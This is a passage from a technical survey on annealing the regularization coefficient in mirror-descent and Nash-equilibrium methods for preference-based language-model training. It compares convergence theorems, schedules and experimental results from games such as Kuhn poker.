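The win-rate terms now cancel exactly, and each step multiplies the tracking error by at most 1 − ητ for any step size η up to 1/τ. At η = 1/τ, the update reaches the equilibrium in one step. But πₜ₊₁ appears on both sides of the update equation, so computing the update is as hard as solving the original problem.

Extragradient and optimistic updates approximate the implicit update. An extragradient update measures win rates against the current policy to take a trial step, then measures them against the trial policy and uses those to take the real step from the original policy. An optimistic update needs only the second measurement, because it takes its trial step using the win rates from the previous trial policy. Cen and colleagues prove that both keep the contraction factor 1 − ητ with a step size η that depends mainly on the size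 of the payoffs and need not shrink with τ.

Their theorem uses an entropy penalty, but a KL penalty towards μ only adds terms linear in each policy, and these cancel when one compares the update with the equilibrium condition. In the three-response game at η = 0.2 and τ = 0.002, small deviations grow by 0.05% per plain update but shrink by 0.13% per extragradient update.

Sokota and colleagues prove linear convergence for the plain update too, but their proof requires η ≤ τ/L². Subtracting 1/2 from every win rate leaves the updates unchanged and makes L at most 1/2, so η ≤ 4τ is enough. The contraction factor is 1/(1 + ητ), because their η corresponds to η/(1 + ητ) in the updates written here.

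Munos and colleagues point out that Shani and colleagues' convergence proof for this kind of update gives a speed that depends on the smallest positive probability in μ. For text, that probability is extremely small. The theorem of Sokota and colleagues covers penalties towards a non-uniform reference policy without such a factor. The dependence therefore seems to come from Shani and colleagues' proof rather than the update, at least for single responses.

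The following table shows how many updates guarantee a tracking error of 0.1, assuming exact win rates and the largest constant step that each theorem allows. The two mirror-descent methods start with an error of 10. For Nash-MD, the table uses the published bound, which does not depend on the starting point.

| τ | Nash-MD | Plain mirror descent | Optimistic mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 3 | 12 |
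| 0.1 | 8,000 | 118 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | 11,516 | 919 |

The optimistic update has no advantage over the plain one in these guarantees until τ falls below about 1/8, after which its advantage grows in proportion to 1/τ. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) gives the same comparison for the unregularized game. To reach a duality gap of ε, one sets τ proportional to ε, up to logarithmic factors. The plain update then takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations, and the optimistic update takes on the order of 1/ε.

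Cen and colleagues' rates depend on the number of actions only logarithmically. They describe this as near independence, but for text the logarithm is not small. They set τ to a quarter of the target gap, divided by the sum of the two players' log action counts. With 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives τ of about 0.000012 for a gap of 0.1, and their bound guarantees that gap after roughly 3.7 million updates.

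The advantage also depends on exact win rates, which Cen and colleagues assume. With sampled win rates and a constant step size, optimistic updates also have an error proportional to η/τ, caused by noise. To keep the same accuracy, halving τ requires a smaller step or more samples per update.

### Halving the coefficient in stages

An alternative to lowering τ a little after every update is to hold it fixed until the tracking error is small, then halve it and repeat. Most of the updates then happen in the last stage. If the number of updates in a stage is proportional to 1/τ, each stage takes twice as many as the one before, so the total is less than twice the number in the last stage. If the number grows like 1/τ², as for plain mirror descent, the total is less than 4/3 of the number in the last stage.

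This leaves out the jump in tracking error at each halving, but the jump matters little for methods with linear convergence, because the number of updates depends only on its logarithm. After a halving to τ, the spreads of the log-probabilities limit the tracking error to 1.5/τ, even if the policy has not moved towards the new target. If this worst case occurs at every halving, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 119, 294, 659 and 1,459 optimistic updates with η = 1/2 at τ = 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The total is 2,531, against 1,379 for a run that starts from μ and stays at τ = 0.01, so staging takes about 1.8 times as many updates.

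When the path moves smoothly, each stage starts much closer to its target than μ is, so it needs fewer updates. In the three-response game, halving τ from 0.02 to 0.01 creates a tracking error of only about 0.0003, whereas μ is about 0.12 from the target. Reaching an error of 0.00001 then takes roughly 650 updates in the last stage, compared with 1,880 from μ, and this saving roughly equals the number of updates used in the earlier stages. Staging also produces a usable policy at every coefficient along the way and does not require choosing the final τ in advance. Cen and colleagues suggest annealing τ in practice and compare it to the "doubling trick", which restarts an algorithm with a longer horizon each time. They omit the analysis, calling it a straightforward generalization.

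The same reasoning applies to Nash-MD, but each stage needs more updates. To make the tracking part of the duality gap as small as the bias, the tracking error has to be about τ², which takes about 8/τ⁴ updates under the bound 8/(τ²(T+1)). The earlier stages add less than 7% to this number, but with the published step sizes, each stage starts by discarding the previous stage's policy.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the cost of going ten times further along the path differs enormously between these approaches:

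| Approach | τ after t updates | Extra updates for a tenfold lower τ |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous decay, sensitivity growing like 1/τ | t^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times as many |
| Continuous decay, bounded sensitivity | t^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as many |
| Staged Nash-MD, tracking error kept near τ² | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Staged plain mirror descent, exact win rates | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
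| Staged optimistic mirror descent, exact win rates | t^(−1) | 10 times as many |

The continuous schedules look worst partly because their calculation includes the 2η² term and a pessimistic estimate of the target's movement, while the last two rows assume exact win rates. With noisy win rates, even a staged optimistic run must use smaller steps or more samples as τ falls, so it needs more computation than the last row shows.

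## Which decay schedules have been proved to reach the true equilibrium?

Several published theorems prove that decaying τ leads to the true equilibrium, whereas the heuristic balance of exponents only suggests schedules. The theorems all concern policies stored as a table of probabilities, and most use an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to KL regularization toward a uniform reference policy. None covers neural networks or uses a pretrained model as the reference. The proved convergence rates depend heavily on whether players observe exact payoffs, only their own sampled payoffs, or sampled payoffs and the opponent's choice.

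### Exact payoffs

Zeng and colleagues study Markov games, in which two players move through a set of states. A preference game for one prompt is the case with a single state. Each player updates the logits of a softmax policy with exact gradient steps. For a fixed τ, Zeng and colleagues prove linear convergence to the regularized equilibrium if the initial error is at most a constant times τ. Uniform starting policies meet this condition when τ is large enough. Annealing must then lower τ in small enough steps that the condition still holds after each one.

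Their first schedule multiplies τ by a constant factor after each stage. Once τ is below 1, a stage needs on the order of 1/τ³ gradient steps, and reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ steps in total. The factor is so close to 1 that τ shrinks very slowly. For the three-response game, treated as a single state with no discounted future, their formula gives a factor of about 0.99991, so halving τ would take roughly 7,400 stages.

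The second schedule lowers τ after every update, keeping it proportional to k^(−1/3), where k is the number of updates. One player's step size falls like k^(−2/3), while the other's stays constant. The error then falls like k^(−1/3), the same rate as with stages. The proof requires one slow player and one fast player, so it does not cover ordinary self-play, where a single policy is its own opponent.

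Both results also assume that the regularized equilibria give every response at least some fixed probability c, however small τ becomes. This rules out any game whose true equilibrium gives some response zero probability. Games over text are normally of this kind, since almost every string is gibberish that loses to any sensible answer.

Zeng and colleagues suspect that the assumption is an artefact of their proof, and they ran two small simulations of the k^(−1/3) schedule. In a game whose equilibrium mixes all actions, the policies oscillated at first and then converged smoothly after about 10,000 updates, by which time τ had fallen from 1 to 0.046. Without regularization, the last policy did not converge, and the average policy converged more slowly than the annealed one. Annealing also worked in a second game, whose deterministic equilibrium violates the assumption. This is weak evidence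 that the assumption is unnecessary, because each player in that game has one action that is better whatever the opponent does, so plain gradient steps also converge. They did not test the hard case, a game in which some responses form a cycle and others have zero probability at equilibrium.

Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, state rates for a class of zero-sum games without requiring a full-support equilibrium. In these games, each player on a network plays a two-player game with every neighbour, so an ordinary two-player game is the smallest example. With plain multiplicative weights on the regularized game, a fixed τ chosen for the target gap ε needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ iterations, up to logarithmic factors, while a diminishing τ needs on the order of ε⁻⁶.

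As convergence rates, these are t^(−1/4) and t^(−1/6). The second matches the more cautious heuristic balance, and the first matches the number of iterations Nash-MD needs to bring its tracking error down to τ². For a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants, the fixed coefficient takes 10⁸ iterations and the diminishing one takes 10¹². Most of that difference comes from lowering τ continuously. Running the fixed version in stages would add only about 7% to its iterations, as it does for Nash-MD. An optimistic method with regularization, which Park and colleagues also list, needs only about 100 iterations for the same gap.

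### Players who see only their own payoffs

Learning is harder under bandit feedback, where a player observes only a noisy payoff for the option it chose. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) used a falling regularization coefficient and proved what they believe is the first finite last-iterate convergence rate in this setting.

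Each player estimates the loss of its chosen option by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that option, and sets the other estimates to zero. A tiny probability would make the estimate enormous, so Cai and colleagues add a clipping term β to the denominator. This reduces the noise but introduces a bias. They also keep every probability above 1/(At²), where A is the number of options. The three sequences are

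η = t^(−5/8), β = t^(−3/8), τ = t^(−1/8).

With high probability, the duality gap after t rounds is at most on the order of √A · t^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. The rate improves to t^(−1/6) for a bound on the expected gap alone.

The exponents come from the same kind of recursion as before. Each update pulls the policy towards the regularized equilibrium at rate ητ = t^(−3/4). Clipping bias adds β/τ to the tracking error and the remaining noise adds η/β, both of which equal t^(−1/4). The probability floor limits the size of the log-probabilities, so the moving target adds at most about ln²(At)/t per update. Dividing that by ητ also gives t^(−1/4), up to logarithms. The square root of the tracking error is then t^(−1/8), the same order as the bias from τ.

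The floor deals with the difficulty that Zeng and colleagues had to rule out by assumption. A response may still disappear from the equilibrium, but the magnitude of its log-probability grows at most like log t rather than 1/τ. For text, though, the bound is useless because of its factor of √A, which is about 10²³⁵ when there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses.

### A speed limit for every schedule

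Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that no algorithm under this kind of feedback can guarantee a root-mean-square gap that falls faster than t^(−1/4). Their argument uses a game with two options per player, in which the first player loses with these probabilities:

| | Opponent's option 1 | Opponent's option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Option 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

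The opponent's equilibrium policy is to choose each option half the time, whatever the value of ε. Against that policy, both of the first player's options lose half the time, so the first player learns nothing about ε, which it needs to know to find its own equilibrium policy.

The first player can learn only while the opponent is away from equilibrium. If the opponent's probabilities are off by δ, changing the sign of ε changes the first player's loss by an amount proportional to δε, which takes about 1/(δε)² observations to detect. Suppose both players have to be within t^(−a) of equilibrium after t rounds. Then δ is at most about t^(−a), and the first player has to resolve an ε of the same size. The available information is about t · t^(−4a), which stays large enough only if a is at most 1/4. If the opponent could play badly during learning, δ could stay at 1/2, and the usual statistical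 rate of t^(−1/2) would apply.

This limit covers every schedule for τ. Lowering τ faster than t^(−1/4) reduces the bias of the regularized equilibrium, but in the worst case the policy cannot track that equilibrium as it moves. The proved constant is small, though, so after 10⁸ rounds the theorem only rules out guaranteeing a gap below about 0.00004. If the gap is measured in expectation, the limit is instead t^(−1/3), because the players can then make rare, large deviations to gather information.

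Fiegel and colleagues also show that a fixed coefficient reaches the limit. They adapt Nash-MD to sampled payoffs and prove a tracking error of at most 2(A+B)/(τ²t), where A and B are the two players' numbers of options. For a run of T rounds, setting the square root of this error equal to τ gives τ of order T^(−1/4), and the final policy's gap has the same order, up to logarithmic factors.

Letting τ fall like t^(−1/4) would remove the need to choose T in advance, but Fiegel and colleagues could not prove that this schedule converges. They attribute this to equilibria on the boundary, where some option has probability zero, because the regularized equilibrium sometimes approaches those too slowly. Under their step-size rule, η would be of order t^(−3/4). The optimistic heuristic balance gave the same two exponents, but it relied on every response keeping positive probability. The most promising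 continuous schedule therefore remains unproved for boundary equilibria, the kind that text would have.

They do prove the t^(−1/4) rate for a staged version, in which each stage roughly doubles the horizon and uses a smaller τ. Since the step sizes make each new stage start from scratch, the players mostly continue with the old stage's policy and switch to the new one with a growing probability. The players need a shared random seed to switch at the same time. A language-model developer could skip this randomized switching, because the old checkpoint can stay in service while the next stage trains.

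*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, replaces the entropy bonus with a log-barrier penalty. According to *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026), that method converges at a rate of t^(−1/4) with high probability, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

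### Preference training observes both responses

The limit on convergence speed depends on players not seeing the opponent's choice, but a preference learner generates both responses and knows which two it compared. Fiegel and colleagues note that observing the opponent's moves would let a player estimate the whole payoff table, with an error that falls as t^(−1/2).

Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, turn this observation into an algorithm and name learning from human preferences as a main application. Their method keeps both policies fixed during each epoch, while the players record the outcome of every pair of options, and doubles the epoch length each time. At the end of an epoch, each player averages these outcomes into an estimated payoff table, solves a regularized version of the estimated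 game and uses the solution for the next epoch. The regularization weight and, with high probability, the duality gap both fall like t^(−1/2), up to logarithms.

The method uses staged annealing with a log-barrier penalty, the sum of log(1/π(y)) over all options. Apart from a constant, this is the number of options times KL(uniform, π), the KL divergence with its arguments reversed. Because of the reversal, losing options disappear more slowly as the penalty weight shrinks. If an option loses by a margin m, the log-barrier with weight γ leaves it a probability of about γ/m, while the usual KL penalty with weight τ leaves it about μ(y) · exp(−m/τ), where μ(y) is its reference probability. With a margin of 0.4 and a weight of 0.01, the log-barrier keeps the option at about 2.5%, while the KL penalty multiplies its reference probability by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

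It matters that a learner keeps sampling losing responses, because comparisons with them can show whether another response is exploitable. An example from Hait and colleagues translates directly into preferences. Response 1 always beats response 2 and ties with response 3, while response 2 may beat response 3 by a tiny margin. The learner can find out whether response 3 is exploitable only by comparing it with response 2, so it has to keep sampling response 2 even though response 2 is a terrible answer. In practice, annealing a KL penalty can prevent this comparison, since it soon makes losing responses too rare to sample.

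Hait and colleagues tested their algorithm for 10⁷ rounds on two security games, with payoff tables of 61 × 21 and 39 × 35. It reached lower gaps than all five alternatives, including those by Cai and colleagues and by Fiegel and colleagues. For most algorithms, the measured speed agreed with the theory. The method would still be impractical for text, because its bound grows with the square of the number of options and it needs an estimate for every pair.

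The following table collects the results. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and t counts updates or rounds.

| Result | Feedback | Coefficient | Gap | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, staged | Exact gradients | Constant factor per stage | t^(−1/3) | Every action keeps positive probability; separate step sizes |
| Zeng and colleagues, continuous | Exact gradients | t^(−1/3) | t^(−1/3) | Same |
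| Park and colleagues, fixed | Exact payoffs | Fixed for target gap | t^(−1/4) | Target gap chosen in advance |
| Park and colleagues, diminishing | Exact payoffs | Falls during the run | t^(−1/6) | Plain multiplicative weights |
| Cai and colleagues | Own sampled payoffs | t^(−1/8) | t^(−1/8) with high probability; t^(−1/6) in expectation | Probability floor |
| Fiegel and colleagues, fixed | Own sampled payoffs | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) at round T | Run length T known |
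| Fiegel and colleagues, staged | Own sampled payoffs | Lower in each stage | t^(−1/4) | Shared random seed |
| Hait and colleagues | Sampled payoffs and opponent's choice | t^(−1/2), log-barrier | t^(−1/2) | Solves an estimated game each epoch |

After 10,000 updates, t^(−1/8) is 0.32, t^(−1/4) is 0.1 and t^(−1/2) is 0.01. Preference training falls between the table's rows because a fitted preference model gives a noiseless probability for any pair of responses, but the win rate of a response against the whole policy has to be estimated from samples.

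### Is there a theorem for annealed magnetic mirror descent?

Sokota and colleagues call their update magnetic mirror descent, with the reference policy acting as the magnet. *NashDreamer* (September 2026) states that no convergence result exists for the annealed version, but there is at least one for matrix games.

Cai and colleagues' update multiplies the old probabilities, raised to the power 1 − ητ, by an exponential of the estimated payoffs. After converting the step size, this is magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet, followed by a projection that enforces the probability floor. Their theorem therefore covers an annealed version of magnetic mirror descent, even with noisy payoffs. They also extend it to games with many states, at a rate just below t^(−1/9), if play returns to every state quickly enough whatever the players do.

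The remark is more accurate for the algorithm as people use it. Without the floor, Fiegel and colleagues could not prove convergence for a closely related update with τ of order t^(−1/4). A non-uniform magnet adds a term τ log μ(y) to each response's payoff. This should be harmless in a small game, but Cai and colleagues do not state a theorem for that case. For a response with reference probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, the term equals −1 at τ = 0.01, which is as large in magnitude as the whole range of win rates. None of these theorems covers sequential games with hidden information, which Fiegel and colleagues leave to future work, or policies that share parameters across situations.

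### Softmax gradients can be exponentially slow

Zeng and colleagues assume positive probabilities because their lower bound on the squared gradient contains the square of the smallest action probability. This factor appears because a softmax gradient changes each logit in proportion to that action's probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) found the same factor in single-player problems in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. They proved linear convergence for a fixed entropy bonus, but the guaranteed time grows exponentially in 1/τ.

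Two options are enough to show why. Suppose one option pays Δ more than the other, and let x be its log-odds and p its probability. One gradient step on the payoff plus the entropy bonus gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 2η p(1 − p)(Δ − τxₜ).

The target is x = Δ/τ. Near it, 1 − p is about exp(−Δ/τ), so each step closes about 2ητ exp(−Δ/τ) of the remaining distance. With Δ = 0.1 and η = 1, halving that distance takes about 760,000 steps at τ = 0.01 and 34 billion at τ = 0.005. Mirror descent closes a fraction ητ of the distance per update regardless of the probabilities, so halving it takes about 69 updates at τ = 0.01 and 139 at τ = 0.005.

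For softmax gradients to keep up with the target, τ has to fall logarithmically. If τ = c/log t, the factor exp(−Δ/τ) becomes t^(−Δ/c), and the policy can track the target when c is larger than Δ. Halving τ requires squaring the number of steps, so with c just above 0.1, τ reaches 0.01 after about 22,000 steps but 0.005 only after about 490 million.

For a single player, falling behind does little harm. Even with no entropy bonus, gradient steps from even odds bring the worse option's probability down to about 0.02% within 22,000 steps. Adjusting a probability that is already tiny is the slow part. In a game with a cycle, the policy needs the pull from τ to stop circling, so the single-player result is less reassuring. But the responses in the cycle keep substantial probabilities, and the exponential factor mainly affects the responses that drop out. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether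 that is enough for convergence under a faster schedule.

The proof does not transfer to neural policies, whose parameters affect many responses at once. An update on a sampled answer can raise the probability of a similar answer that was never sampled, which cannot happen with a table of separate logits. But a policy gradient estimated from the model's own samples still weights each response by its probability, as in the tabular case, so very unlikely responses get almost no direct update, however τ changes. Methods that fit the mirror-descent update by regression aim for changes in log-probability that do not shrink with the probability. They achieve this for responses in the training data, but for other responses only as far as the network generalizes.

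### Annealing against a fixed small coefficient

The simplest alternative to a schedule, used by Cen and colleagues, is to choose an acceptable gap and fix τ in proportion to it. None of the theorems shows annealing to be faster than this by more than a constant factor. In Park and colleagues' results, a diminishing τ is much slower, and under bandit feedback a fixed τ already reaches the best possible rate. Two runs that end at the same τ have the same bias, so annealing can only do better by ending with a smaller tracking error. In the three-response game, the earlier stages cancelled out that advantage.

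Annealing does remove the need to choose the final τ in advance, and it gives better guarantees for intermediate policies. For a run planned for 10⁸ rounds, Fiegel and colleagues' bound for fixed τ is too loose to be useful during the first 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds, ignoring constants, it limits the gap to about 0.1, while the bound for their staged version limits it to about 0.03.

Annealing does not increase the required τ, so it does not fix a training method that becomes unstable when τ is small.

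## What goes wrong when the coefficient becomes small?

Every annealing schedule ends with the policy training at a small τ, where the pull towards the reference policy may no longer cancel mirror descent's outward spiral. Losing responses also become too rare to sample, and random errors in the estimated win rates take longer to fade.

### The spiral returns

The first problem appears in ten updates of the three-response game. Both runs below start at μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and use plain mirror descent on the regularized game, with exact win rates and a large step size of η = 2. The tracking error, KL(π_τ, πₜ), is measured against each run's own regularized equilibrium.

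| Update | Policy at τ = 0.1 | Error | Policy at τ = 0.01 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.101 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.122 |
| 2 | (0.14, 0.38, 0.48) | 0.063 | (0.14, 0.37, 0.50) | 0.153 |
| 5 | (0.21, 0.22, 0.57) | 0.031 | (0.19, 0.13, 0.68) | 0.198 |
| 8 | (0.33, 0.21, 0.46) | 0.016 | (0.46, 0.06, 0.48) | 0.238 |
| 10 | (0.34, 0.26, 0.40) | 0.010 | (0.66, 0.07, 0.27) | 0.271 |

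Both policies first overshoot towards c, which beats the initially common b. At τ = 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the policy's log-probability difference from μ, so the overshoot stays mild and the path turns inwards. At τ = 0.01, each update removes only a fiftieth, and the policy moves towards c and then a. After ten updates, b beats the policy 65.6% of the time, which is worse than the 64% that the best rival won at the start.

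Small deviations grow when τ falls below a threshold that is roughly proportional to η. The threshold was about 0.0044 at η = 0.2 and is about 0.046 here. A smaller fixed step size η therefore only postpones the problem, because a schedule that lowers τ alone will eventually cross the threshold. The policy then keeps circling instead of settling, although the spread of log(πₜ/μ) cannot exceed 1/τ.

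### Losing responses drop out of the sample

Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under μ, and one beats the other 90% of the time. At the regularized equilibrium, the log-odds of the better response are 0.4/τ, so the worse response appears once in 56 samples at τ = 0.1, once in about 3,000 at τ = 0.05 and once in about 485 million at τ = 0.02. Once τ is small enough, a training run no longer samples the worse response and so gets no more information about it.

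Importance weighting, the division by sampling probability described earlier, corrects for this on average, but individual estimates can be very large. At τ = 0.05, when the worse response occasionally appears and wins, its estimated payoff is about 3,000, although its true win rate is about 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, that one estimate raises the worse response's log-odds from −8 to about +22. The policy then gives the worse response almost every time, and the better one is too rare to sample. The clipping term and probability floor of Cai and colleagues limit such jumps.

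Policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) avoid the huge weights. PPO removes the incentive to change a sampled action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one round of updates. But it still learns directly only from the actions it samples. A batch of 4,096 decisions would contain the worse response about once at τ = 0.05 and almost certainly not at all at τ = 0.02.

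### Noise builds up

Sampling noise matters even when every response remains common. If two wordings win equally often and each update estimates their win rates from 50 comparisons each, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 0.1. With η = 0.2, each update adds a random amount of about 0.02 to the log-odds, while the penalty removes a fraction ητ of whatever has accumulated.

At τ = 0.1, the accumulated noise levels off at a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical swing moves the policy from an even split to 52.5% against 47.5%. At τ = 0.001, the noise levels off at 1.0, and a typical swing reaches 73% against 27%. Lowering η by the same factor of 100 brings the noise back down to 0.1, but the pull per update is then 10,000 times weaker than at τ = 0.1, and halving an old error takes about 350,000 updates instead of 34.

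These swings are harmless when the wordings are tied. In a preference cycle, they make the policy exploitable by a rival, and once τ is below the spiral threshold, the update amplifies the swings.

In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw a pattern consistent with this in two small poker games. They trained three regularized methods at a range of fixed coefficients and plotted the final exploitability (half the duality gap), which gave a roughly U-shaped curve for each method. For magnetic mirror descent, a large coefficient moved the solution away from the true equilibrium, while a very small one didn't stabilize training enough against sampling noise. A coefficient of 0.2 worked well for every method in both games.

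### Lowering the coefficient in Kuhn poker

The same paper contains the most direct test of annealing with sampled payoffs and a neural network, which uses Kuhn poker. This game has three cards (jack, queen and king) and two players, who each put in one chip and may then bet one more. The game has only 12 information states, the distinct situations in which a player may have to act, so Yu and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly.

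In one experiment, a small network was trained with PPO while the coefficient fell linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001. The learning rate either stayed constant or fell linearly to zero, and each setting was run four times. In every setting, exploitability fell steadily at first, then rose as the coefficient became small, and eventually diverged. Lowering the learning rate as well slowed training but did not prevent the divergence.

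Payoffs in Kuhn poker range from −2 to 2 chips, four times the range of a win rate. The starting coefficients are therefore comparable to 0.05 and 0.1 in a preference game, and the final coefficient is comparable to 0.00025.

Some actions in the game also become rare quickly as the coefficient shrinks. A player who calls a bet with the jack always loses two chips, while folding loses one. With a uniform reference policy, a player at the regularized equilibrium makes this call about once in 150 opportunities at a coefficient of 0.2, and about once in 485 million at 0.05. The player loses nothing by dropping this call. It is harder to decide how often to bluff with a weak card and how often to call a possible bluff. More bluffing makes calling more profitable, and the extra calls then make bluffing less profitable, so the two frequencies can cycle as responses do in a preference cycle.

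Yu and colleagues conclude that annealing is "inherently unstable in the stochastic setting". They accept that careful tuning might help, but note that the convergence condition for magnetic mirror descent ties the coefficient to the step size, so anyone lowering the coefficient must tune both schedules together. They consider this unattractive in a general-purpose solver and prefer to keep the coefficient fixed and update the reference policy.

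The test supports the practical objection better than it supports the word "inherently", because it covers only one game, one optimizer, one shape of schedule and two starting values. The settings shared across the paper's experiments also include an entropy coefficient of 0.1, and it is unclear from the description of the test whether the annealed coefficient replaced it. If it stayed on, the total regularization never became small, and the divergence would need another explanation.

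### Annealed runs that worked

Sokota and colleagues earlier annealed magnetic mirror descent in the same game with better results. They stored the policy as a table, computed exact payoffs, and set both η and τ to 1/√t. They used similar schedules in 2×2 Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves), a small version of Liar's Dice, and Leduc poker. On average across the games, the final policies approached equilibrium at a rate comparable to that of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard algorithm for solving poker-like games.

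In these schedules, η and τ both fall like 1/√t, so their ratio stays constant. This is enough to control the spiral if the ratio starts low enough. But the target's movement relative to the pull, |Δτ|/(ητ²), also stays constant, while the sufficient conditions for tracking require it to go to zero. Those conditions therefore don't guarantee the convergence that Sokota and colleagues observed.

They also tried a constant step size, η = 0.1, with τ = 0.2/√t on single turns of the board game Diplomacy, written as payoff tables with up to 50 options per player. CFR tended to do better in short runs, but magnetic mirror descent tended to catch up in longer ones. In the three-response game, this schedule would cross the spiral threshold after about 8,400 updates, and small deviations would not double until about update 22,000. A run can therefore look convergent for a long time under a schedule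 that eventually fails. The Diplomacy games have different payoffs, so their thresholds will differ.

With sampled payoffs, Sokota and colleagues used much larger coefficients. In Kuhn poker they set τ = 50/√t and η = 0.1/√t, so the ratio of η to τ was 500 times smaller than in the exact version. With this schedule, τ takes 62,500 iterations to fall to 0.2 and 2.5 billion to reach 0.001. In the three larger Diplomacy games, they started with a larger τ when the estimates were noisier: 20 with plain importance-weighted estimates, 10 after subtracting a running payoff estimate to reduce the noise, and 2 with running averages, which are biased but much less noisy. A sampled version of CFR generally did better than magnetic mirror descent when both used the plain estimates, but Sokota and colleagues report no divergence.

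Their largest annealed runs trained neural networks with a modified PPO on 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, another board game with hidden moves. Both η and τ fell as 1/√t and ended at 0.05 after 10 million time steps. To estimate exploitability, they trained a separate opponent against each final policy. An exploitability of 1 means this opponent wins every game, and 0 means it only breaks even. Between 1 million and 10 million steps, average exploitability fell from 0.34 to 0.20 in Dark Hex and from 0.37 to 0.15 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Ordinary PPO did not improve in either game.

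These results show that annealing can work with a network and sampled payoffs, at least down to a coefficient of 0.05. They don't show convergence to the true equilibrium. Both final estimates are well above zero, and they are lower bounds because the trained opponent may miss weaknesses. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with a coefficient fixed at 0.05, so part of the improvement may come from longer training with regularization.

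### Following the path without self-play

Gemp and colleagues avoid the spiral by changing what the algorithm minimizes. At each temperature, they add up how much each player could gain by switching to its best response in the regularized game. This sum is zero at the regularized equilibrium, and the algorithm updates all players' strategies together to reduce it. Because the updates reduce a shared objective instead of having each player respond to the others, the ordinary self-play cycle does not arise.

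Their basic solver raises 1/τ by a fixed amount at each stage, so τ shrinks by a smaller fraction each time. They prove that, with exact gradients, the solver converges to the end of the path if the path is unique and never doubles back, the equilibrium is not too sensitive to 1/τ, and each solution is close enough to the next for gradient descent to find it.

Sampling causes a different problem here, because the best response to one sampled action can differ from the best response to the opponent's whole policy. In an example from Gemp and colleagues, the opponent plays two actions equally often. The player's first action always scores 0. The second and third each score 1 against a different opposing action and −2 against the other, so they average −0.5 and the first action is best. But against any single sampled action, either the second or the third scores highest, so a solver that averages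 these sampled best responses never picks the first.

The bias is smaller at higher temperatures. At τ = 1, the average sampled response gives the first action a probability of 26%, compared with 45% for the correct regularized response. As τ approaches zero, the first figure falls to 0% and the second rises to 100%. Annealing therefore increases the bias as the solution approaches the true equilibrium. Mirror descent mostly avoids this bias because estimated payoffs enter its log-probabilities linearly.

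Gemp and colleagues add more corrections for the bias in their full algorithm and report good approximations in games with up to seven players and 21 actions each. Some bias remains, so they do not claim that the algorithm is guaranteed to converge. Their method also requires an estimate of each player's best response, which is much harder to obtain over all possible texts than over 21 actions.

### Schedule, step size or function approximation?

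In the simulation by Zeng and colleagues that oscillated and then settled, the gradients were exact and the step sizes were constant. It oscillated early, while τ was large, and τ was still about 0.027 after all 50,000 iterations, so the run never tested very small values. One player's step size was ten times the other's, and the players took turns updating, so the dynamics differ from those of simultaneous self-play.

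| Test | Payoffs | Policy | Coefficient | Step size or learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Kuhn poker | Sampled | Network | 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001, linear | Constant | Improves, then diverges |
| Yu and colleagues, Kuhn poker | Sampled | Network | 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001, linear | Linear to zero | Improves more slowly, then diverges |
| Sokota and colleagues, Kuhn poker | Exact | Table | 1/√t | 1/√t | Converges |
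| Sokota and colleagues, Kuhn poker | Sampled | Table | 50/√t | 0.1/√t | No divergence reported |
| Sokota and colleagues, board games | Sampled | Network | Like 1/√t, to 0.05 | Like 1/√t, to 0.05 | Exploitability falls |
| Zeng and colleagues, two-state game | Exact | Table | k^(−1/3), to 0.027 | Constant | Oscillates, then converges |

In Yu and colleagues' runs with a constant learning rate, the ratio of step size to coefficient rose 200-fold or 400-fold, depending on the starting coefficient. This growth could explain why those runs diverged, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the runs with a falling learning rate also diverged. When both fall linearly, the learning rate to zero and the coefficient to 0.001, the ratio never exceeds its starting value. With exact payoffs and a tabular policy, mirror descent should then fall behind the moving equilibrium rather than spiral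 away from it.

A falling learning rate is only a rough substitute for a falling η. Yu and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each gradient by its recent size. When rarely sampled actions produce tiny gradients, this rescaling can partly undo the reduction in step size.

The linear schedule also suits the path poorly, because relative cuts in τ matter there. When τ falls linearly from 0.2 to 0.001, the final halving takes up only 0.5% of the run, although in theory it needs most of the updates. With a 1/√t schedule, the final halving takes up 75% of the run. The schedule probably isn't the only cause, since very small fixed coefficients also gave poor results in the same paper.

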